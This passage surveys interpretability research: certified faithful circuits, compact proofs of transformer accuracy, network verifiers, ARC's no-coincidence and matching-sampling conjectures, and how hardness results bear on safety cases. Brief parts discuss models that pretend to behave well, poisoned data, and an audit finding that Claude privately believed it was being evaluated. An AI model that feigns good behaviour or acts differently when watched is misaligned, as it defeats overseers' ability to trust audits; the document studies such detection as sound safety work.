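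A monotonic test also gives a way to find the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that does so is faithful, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them. The smallest faithful circuits are therefore the smallest hitting sets of the blocking sets. For example, if the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and all larger sets that contain one of these, the smallest circuits are {a, b} and {a, c}.

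Hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers often handle it well. The algorithm tests sets of one component, then two, then three, and computes the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets it has found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that hitting set, so if the hitting set is itself faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues tested these methods on four small vision networks, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The MNIST digit network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The CIFAR-10 network classifies small colour photographs and has 72 convolutional filters, which each detect a local pattern anywhere in the image. The other two networks recognise traffic signs (GTSRB) and guide a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

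They used three images for each circuit, all from one class in the classification tasks. A classifier's circuit counted as robust if its score for the right class stayed within a tolerance of the model's score for every small change to these images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.015 on CIFAR-10, and the tolerance was 2 for both. They ran the same greedy search twice, once testing faithfulness only on the three images and once with the verifier.

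| Network | Components | Robust, by sampling | Time, by sampling | Time, certified | Size, by sampling | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

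All the certified circuits were robust, as the method requires. Certification took about 2,000 times as long as sampling on MNIST and 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10, but added only about three components to the average circuit. The sampled circuits therefore failed because the search did not favor robust circuits, not because small robust ones were lacking.

This changes when the guarantee has to cover more inputs. With pixel changes of up to 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified ones averaged 28.8 of the 34 neurons. An explanation that includes 85 per cent of the network hardly simplifies it. Even this range covers only images that look almost the same as the three originals, so the guarantee is far from global faithfulness.

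Circuits were also sensitive to the values that replaced their missing components. On CIFAR-10, only 46 per cent of the circuits found using zeros as replacements, and 33 per cent of those found using average activations, stayed within the tolerance for all permitted replacement values. These figures exclude the 31 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Each certified circuit took about 90 minutes to produce and kept roughly 66 of the 72 filters.

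To study minimality, Hadad and colleagues ran the hitting-set method on single MNIST images. The network has 6,579 sets of up to three neurons, so each image required thousands of queries, which they spread over 14 parallel processes. Some greedy circuits were as small as the lower bound. In other cases, the method itself found a circuit and certified it as faithful and the smallest possible.

A certificate that takes less computation already works for language models, but it guarantees something else. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit wouldn't change if someone slightly edited the examples used to find it. They run an existing discovery method on many random subsets of the examples, keep the components it selects almost every time, and leave out those on which the runs disagree. If each run drops 90 per cent of the examples and a decision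 needs more than 90 per cent agreement, the guarantee covers any four insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples.

On GPT-2 small, the circuits found this way had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or higher accuracy. The approach scales because it only requires repeating the search. However, a circuit can be perfectly stable in this sense and still disagree with the model on untested inputs.

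### Compact proofs

A proof about a model doesn't have to treat every input separately if someone understands how the model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all.

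The trained models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A number's position in the sequence hardly matters.

Each proof consists of a general theorem, which shows that a certain calculation on the weights always gives a valid lower bound, and a record of that calculation for one model. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. Their 102 strategies include the following:

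| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its separate paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also treat many smaller numbers together | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the attention matrix by one of low rank | 2^22 | 67.5% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of the numbers in a sequence. If the model is right on every related sequence that contains at most one value besides the largest number and the last number, it must also be right on sequences that mix several such values. The proof therefore covers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it assumes the worst possible order. An input counts as wrong unless the proof establishes that the model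 gets it right, so the bound is below the true accuracy.

Because the model largely ignores numbers well below the maximum, Gross and colleagues could shorten the proof further by considering all of these numbers at once and assuming the worst case.

Understanding also helps to avoid needlessly loose bounds on sums. Suppose y is 0 or 1, and a proof must bound f + g from below, where f = −10y and g is 10y plus a small term that depends on z. Minimising f and g separately gives about −10, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g. The true minimum is close to 0. Moving the average of g for each value of y into f first cancels the large terms, so only the small term needs a worst-case bound. In the table, this trick doubles the proved accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

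Bounds were also tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. The matrix that determines attention is close to rank one: its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. Among proofs that rely on the rank-one approximation, the proved accuracy tended to be higher when this ratio was larger.

However, Gross and colleagues could not compress some parts of the models. They knew that the attention head copies numbers, but not how its matrices do this with only 32 dimensions for 64 numbers. They found no way to bound the copying step with little computation, so they had to multiply out the matrices.

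Gross and colleagues also found that small errors can accumulate into useless bounds. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, and a rank-one approximation of the product is very accurate. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but a proof must then allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing about the model's accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical behaviour.

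These experiments support the view that mechanistic understanding can shorten proofs, but the shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Reducing the number of operations from 2^25 to 2^21 lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points, in models that are almost always right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give both a tight bound and a short proof. A weak bound is useful for grading because it shows how much of the model's accuracy the explanation fails to account for.

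### From toy models to language models

In 2025, Wu and colleagues extended compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, such as combining two permutations. They found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. In both projects, people had to write a new proof strategy by hand for each task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The proposed proof compares the crosscoder's reconstruction with the real activations and carries the error bound forward from layer to layer. Each layer can multiply the error by as much as its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that factor were 10 in each of four layers,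 an error of 0.01 could grow to 100.

These bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but too weak to guarantee anything about a whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. Training with a penalty on such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

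General-purpose verifiers have improved through an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers run all the tools themselves on the same kind of hardware and compare their speed and scalability (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). According to Hadad and colleagues, the leading verifiers can handle models with millions of parameters and routinely certify moderately large image classifiers, but transformers remain a major challenge.

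The limit depends on the property being verified as well as the number of parameters. Verifying a property for small changes to one image is much easier than verifying it for all images, and a network trained to be robust is easier to verify than an ordinary one of the same size.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to language models one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders as readable stand-ins for parts of a model. Swapping one word for a synonym can change which features are most active. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the 20 strongest autoencoder features before and after such a swap had an average overlap of 0.27, where 1 would mean identical sets.

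To get a guarantee, they join a layer and its stand-in into one network, much as Hadad and colleagues do with circuits, and bound the largest difference between the two outputs. An adversarial search gives a lower bound by finding a difference that occurs, and the verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers, so the verifier's weakness can't be the only reason for the poor results there. The method also works for stand-ins for layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

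Training an autoencoder using the verifier's bounds reduced the certified difference by about 90 per cent in one GPT-2 layer. But Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest under every permitted change. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym swaps.

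None of these certificates covers a whole language model. The verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff record the activations that sample sentences produce at each layer and verify the region these span. A rewording they didn't sample could produce activations outside that region. To combine the certificates into one for the whole model, they would have to show that everything one block can output lies within the region verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is about five times too small.

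## Whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation that can be found

Compact proofs gave weak guarantees because a proof has to allow for the worst way small errors could combine. An estimate can instead assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel, and someone can correct it by pointing out a reason why they don't. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to explain neural networks by this weaker standard. Its explanations are meant as input for an algorithm that predicts what the network will do, so people don't have to be able to read them. The plan works only if surprising behaviour always has a short explanation that can be found with reasonable effort.

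### The no-coincidence conjecture

Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but mathematicians believe it because they know of no reason for π to favour any digit. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits, they would expect to find a reason, though perhaps not a proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) proposes a formal version of it.

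The formal version concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A reversible circuit is a logic circuit that never sends two different inputs to the same output. These circuits are unrelated to the ones interpretability researchers look for. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations once they are deep enough. For a random permutation, the chance of P is easy to estimate:

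1. The first 2n bits are free, so 2^(2n) inputs end in n zeros.
2. Each of them has a chance of 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so there should be about 2^n such cases.
3. The chance that there are none is about (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)), which is close to e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of them should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10^(−445).

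Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. ARC defines a random circuit as having n² layers of n gates, with each gate acting on three bits, which for n = 20 gives fewer than 10^70,000 possible circuits. The probability of drawing the bit-flipping circuit at random is therefore above 10^(−70,000), while the estimated probability that a random permutation has property P is about 10^(−455,000). So almost all circuits with property P should have it because of their structure rather than by chance.

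The conjecture is that this structure can always be written down. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice π, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the circuit's size.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

ARC chose this property partly because V can't meet the conditions by testing a few inputs. In a random circuit with n = 100, only about one in 10^30 of the relevant inputs breaks the property, so the circuit would pass any feasible number of tests.

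V may accept some circuits that lack the property, so it is not a proof checker. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n, independently of the first n. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part could then violate the property, each with a chance of 2^(−n), so the property holds with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent. ARC expects that pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for V to accept such a circuit, whether or not it has the property. These circuits are rare enough to fit within the 1 per cent.

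### Why 99 per cent matters

If V never accepted a circuit without property P, then π would be a short proof that a circuit has P, and one can show that every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Never accepting a circuit without P is the sensible reading of "100 per cent", because V must still accept the few circuits that have P.

Any formula with n variables can be turned into a circuit on 3n bits, split into n-bit blocks x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x satisfies the formula, and flips every bit of z if it doesn't. An input with z = 0 then gives an output with z = 0 exactly when x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A V that made no mistakes would therefore put a coNP-complete problem in NP, which implies NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a V exists, because P is a claim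 about every input.

The 99 per cent version of the conjecture is much weaker, and most researchers' belief that NP and coNP differ isn't evidence against it. It would still follow from NP = coNP if fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have the property. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thinks the share is very likely that small, and says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the share didn't tend to zero.

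The computational no-coincidence conjecture is hard to settle in either direction. An unconditional disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. A proof may not exist even if the conjecture is true. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of set theory can't decide it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Evidence is more likely to come from a specific verifier that keeps passing tests, or from a refutation that relies on a cryptographic assumption. ARC's blog listed no resolution in November 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones, but only under an additional assumption that at least one commenter saw no reason to believe.

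### What its truth or falsity would mean for networks

ARC is interested in the conjecture because of an analogy with neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which is as surprising as a circuit having property P. If surprising properties always come from structure that someone can describe, the network's low loss should have an explanation. ARC writes that refuting the conjecture might make it lose faith in this idea and change direction.

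*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. But the first condition covers every circuit with property P, so the conjecture is false if each candidate V has even a sparse family of exceptions, and gradient descent might never produce circuits like those exceptions. If the conjecture is true, suitable advice exists, but it doesn't follow that anyone can find it. V might also accept advice that can't naturally be read as a description of structure.

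Dunbar and Aaronson also try to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks by replacing the reversible circuit with a wide network that has random weights. The new rare property is that no input from a chosen set makes all n outputs negative. If the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 2^(−n) chance of making them all negative, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

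However, deep, very wide networks with the common activation function max(0, z), called ReLU, give similar outputs for almost all inputs. If two inputs are at right angles to each other, the correlation between their outputs is 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation instead shrinks to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU once its average of 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and continues to fall. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth. The theorem also covers only a fixed set of inputs, while the rare property needs exponentially many. These networks are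 therefore a proposed test bed for the conjecture, and the result does not yet cover trained networks.

### Matching random sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns yes/no properties. In 2025 ARC moved to the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs would. Sampling 10,000 random inputs gives a typical error of 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation. In general, 1/ε² runs give a squared error of ε² times the variance.

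The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, the hypothesis that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator, meaning one that deduces its answer from the network's structure. For any weights and any target error ε, this estimator would match the accuracy of sampling in the same time, up to a constant factor. It would be given an explanation π about as long as the list of weights.

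A mechanistic estimator does not extend a pattern from tested inputs to untested ones without a structural reason. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a circuit with 20 input bits, but the circuit outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. Without a structural reason to extend the pattern, a mechanistic estimator would revise its estimate for only those 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, giving an average of about 0.0001.

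With a good explanation, the same kind of estimator can do better than random sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 in 49 per cent of cases. It takes about 10,000 random samples to distinguish this from 50 per cent. If π specifies which ten bits matter, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact answer.

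This first version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the average. ARC therefore splits the input into a random part x and a context c, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. Since π can't depend on c, it has to help find the average for many different values of c.

The hardness theorems don't rule this principle out. If a network encodes a logical formula, computing its average output exactly means counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard. But sampling only estimates that average. If a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, the true average is 2^(−100), and an estimate of zero is as good as sampling until the number of samples reaches about 2^100. An estimator can therefore match sampling without determining whether the formula is satisfiable.

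### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a model causing a catastrophe, much better than sampling can. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−18), and it would take about 10^18 samples to see one case. Someone who knows the three conditions can instead estimate each probability separately and multiply them. ARC says this takes about three million samples, but that gives only one expected hit per condition. Estimating each probability to within about 10 per cent takes closer to 300 million samples, which is still a negligible fraction of 10^18.

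The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a single cause produced all three, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that behaves badly on purpose would be an obvious example. The explanation therefore has to include any mechanism that links the conditions, and finding such links is the difficult part.

### Building the explanation during training

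A good explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle therefore requires that, for every training algorithm, there is an explaining algorithm that produces π and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. The explaining algorithm has access to the random choices made in training, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. The estimates must be as accurate as sampling, on average over those choices.

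In the worst-case theorems about circuits, an algorithm receives a finished network and has to find what someone may have hidden in it. If a programmer hides a clique in the weights, finding it from the weights may be infeasible, but an observer who watched the programmer choose the clique could write it down. If the programmer never knew whether the network contained a clique, the explaining algorithm doesn't need to determine that either, for the reason given above about satisfiable formulas.

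Cryptography suggests that access to training may be necessary, as well as helpful, for explaining a model. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that an efficient observer can learn nothing from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and that ARC should record each new structure as training adds it. An auditor who receives only the finished weights can't use this approach.

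If finding the explanation takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which a developer could accept. The explanation also doesn't have to be checkable. Suppose training tries many candidate weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the record without verifying it. The guarantee would come from a theorem about the explaining algorithm, if someone proves one, rather than from checking the individual explanation.

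### Results for random half-spaces and formulas

ARC started with problems that contain no learned structure and need no explanation. One such problem is to estimate how often a random vector x has a non-negative product with each of k given vectors. This is the probability that all k units in a single ReLU layer are active. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, the probability is 1/3. Treating the two conditions as independent gives 1/4, so a good estimator has to use the angle.

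ARC's method multiplies the conditions together one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the product with the best low-degree polynomial approximation, which stops the calculation from growing exponentially. With 100 dimensions and as much computing time as 10,000 samples would take, the polynomial has degree 2. Finally, it computes the exact average of the last polynomial.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends this approach to other problems. For random half-spaces, and for counting the satisfying assignments of random 3-SAT formulas, its methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. For the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, they fall further short of sampling. If the entries are 1 and −1, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are pairwise uncorrelated. These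 results concern averages over random instances, so they are consistent with the worst-case hardness of the same problems.

### Cumulant propagation in random networks

The most developed result is for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output on normally distributed inputs without running the network.

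Their method, called cumulant propagation, describes the activations of each layer by summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method works like this:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
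2. Compute the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer, for which there is an exact formula. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂, for example, has variance 9 + 16 = 25.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial that fits well for a normal distribution with the current mean and variance, and use it to estimate the cumulants of the activations up to some order K.
4. Repeat this for each layer. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

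For a single unit max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers, the weighted sums are no longer exactly normal, but in a wide network each adds up many activations with random weights, so they are close to normal and their higher cumulants are small.

Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are an exception, because they don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues compute them separately and more carefully. When they left out this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

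For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a target squared error of at most about 1/n², and the guarantee holds on average over random weights.

The extra speed comes from a tensor decomposition. At width n = 256, the third-order cumulants form a tensor with about 16.8 million entries. The method stores this tensor in a factorised form that takes on the order of n² numbers, and it preserves that form from layer to layer. It therefore never has to search for a decomposition, much as an explaining algorithm wouldn't have to search for structure it had tracked as it formed.

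In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The methods often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC did not seriously try to optimise them for hardware.

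The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With a computing budget of about 5,700 samples, sampling estimates the probability of a 1 less accurately than always guessing zero once that probability falls below 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic method still had a relative error below 30 per cent when the probability was about 1 in 570,000.

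Because the estimates are differentiable, they can also be used to train a network by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a larger random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees don't apply once the weights are no longer random.

ARC has since opened the problem to the public. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entrants' published methods, the first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32, far deeper than those on which ARC's own method beat sampling. Most of the best-scoring entries had no public description, so it isn't clear how much they will add to the theory.

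### The first step towards trained networks

ARC has reported partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer of random weights, in which only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work on these networks, because training can produce output weights that make high-order cumulants the largest.

The new approach approximates the network's output, before its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor with d indices. These tensors serve as the explanation π, and the cumulants of the output are infinite sums of their products. The tensors fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them while gradient descent trains the output weights.

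The remaining problem is to add up the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. For moderate widths, the estimator has to identify which products are too small to matter, and ARC was still working on a way to do this in 2025.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and updating an explanation after each training step would be the inductive step. One idea for that step is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again. That distribution would be a compressed description of what the network has learned.

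*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure, and that continued failure to do so would be a "huge red flag". In comments on his post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who now directs the organisation, writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He says it would be a huge milestone to explain the AlgZoo models, a set of small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The results so far therefore support the principle mainly in cases where there is no structure to explain.

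### The missing definition

The matching sampling principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined precisely. Without that word, the principle would be trivial, because random sampling itself meets the requirements on time and accuracy.

The Alignment Research Center instead offers a working rule that an estimator must never extrapolate from observed behaviour to unobserved behaviour, either for the whole model or for any of its components. The estimator may use randomness to choose what to examine, but it can't treat that sample as representative. The rule is meant to prevent a model from passing a test by behaving well only on the test inputs.

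ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough in practice about which algorithms count. They do agree about cumulant propagation, which uses no samples, and the theorem about it doesn't depend on the definition. But until someone defines the term, the general principle can't be proved or refuted. Nor can it provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, which the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests it might do.

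### Facts that come from data

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined obstacles to the plan in a series of posts featured on ARC's blog. Matolcsi's main concern is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed it in the training data, and anyone explaining the behaviour has to accept that as a fact. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, their explanation can't distinguish an honest model from one that is pretending.

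A related problem is how to divide limited computing time among the things that need explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and have none left to find the mechanism behind a deception.

ARC currently proposes to learn facts about the data from samples, because nature hasn't been optimised to deceive anyone, and to analyse the model's computation mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then use the weights to deduce the model's average output. This uses the samples more efficiently than running the model on each of them. Christiano adds that an explanation only needs to capture the structure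 a model has learned. The estimator can work out unstructured details as it gets more computing time, so nobody has to decide beforehand which details need explaining.

This answers part of the objection. The rules of chess define a chess program's whole environment, so explaining its behaviour requires no brute facts about the world, and Christiano expects an explanation to predict the program's win rate more efficiently than playing the games would. For a model trained on human text, someone still has to separate what the model learned about the world from what it does with that knowledge. ARC had spent very little time on this problem by 2026. Deliberately poisoned data would also undermine the assumption that the data are not designed to deceive.

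### Whether explanations exist and whether anyone can find them

The Hadamard conjecture offers some evidence about both halves of ARC's plan. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular, and the conjecture states that one exists for every size divisible by four. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such matrices of size 668 is about 10^(−202,000). Yet *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge and others, working with Claude, found one of that size and one for every other multiple of four up to 2,000 that had lacked a known example. Known constructions explain why many sizes work, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for why all of them should. ARC's view implies that either the conjecture is false or there is a simple reason that they missed.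 The new matrices make it less likely that the conjecture is false, but they don't provide a simple reason for it to be true.

Christiano splits the plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising result they have found. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People both found and explained the phenomena of mathematics by hand, so if gradient descent finds the mechanisms in a network, it might also find their explanations. He gives this "less than 50-50" odds, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent.

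The historical argument is weaker for the second bet than for the first. Some explanations were found centuries after the observation. The delay doesn't count against their existence, but a method that has to explain models as they are trained can't wait that long. Mathematicians also tend to choose problems that look approachable, whereas gradient descent selects for low loss whether or not anyone can explain the result.

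In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a parallel conjecture about explanations that people can understand, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. ARC's principle could hold even if theirs fails, since an algorithm might make excellent predictions using a trillion-parameter explanation that nobody could read. The reverse is also possible, because a summary that people find illuminating may be too imprecise to predict a network's average output as well as a few thousand random samples do.

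## What the hardness results mean for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. The company uses eight numbered claims to argue that misalignment in its models (goals or behaviour that nobody intended) poses a low risk of catastrophe. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Its four subclaims are based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training these models received, and an alignment assessment of the models.

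In a safety case, an auditor might use interpretability to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, that no input can trigger one, or that harm is rarer than some stated rate. The hardness results affect these claims very differently.

### Three claims and what settles them

Suppose we have a network and a fast test that recognises harmful outputs.

| Claim | What settles it | Worst-case difficulty |
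|---|---|---|
| Presence: some input makes the model do harm | One such input | Easy to check, NP-hard to find |
| Absence: no input makes the model do harm | A proof that covers every input | coNP-complete |
| Rate: a random input leads to harm with probability below p | Random samples, at a chosen level of confidence | #P-hard to compute exactly, easy to bound by sampling unless p is tiny |

For networks with max(0, z) units, the first two rows restate the theorem of Katz, Barrett and colleagues about verification.

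Showing that a model lacks a certain mechanism is even harder than showing that it never produces a certain output. Deciding whether there is a circuit of limited size that reproduces a behaviour on every input is Σp2-complete, so confirming that there is none is Πp2-complete. Even checking a circuit that a critic offers as a counterexample is a coNP problem.

The table also assumes that someone can recognise harm quickly. This is reasonable for an output that contains a stolen password, but not for a subtle flaw in 10,000 lines of code. If harm is difficult to recognise, even its presence is hard to establish.

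### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

An auditor can show that a mechanism is present without using a search method that is guaranteed to find it. A lucky guess or an unreliable heuristic is enough, because anyone can check the result by running the model on the input, observing the harmful output, then switching off the suspected components to see whether the output changes. This check takes a handful of runs, however large the network is.

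*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes findings of this kind from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The team trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in text and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team corroborated its findings with independent methods. Neither the findings nor the corroboration required a complete explanation of the model.

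Corroboration matters because interpretability methods produce false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Large dictionaries make false positives more likely. If each of 131,000 features had a 1 per cent chance of looking like a deception feature by accident, an auditor would expect about 1,300 false alarms. A convincing case that a mechanism is present therefore needs both an experiment on the model and a comparison with something that lacks the mechanism, such as an untrained network.

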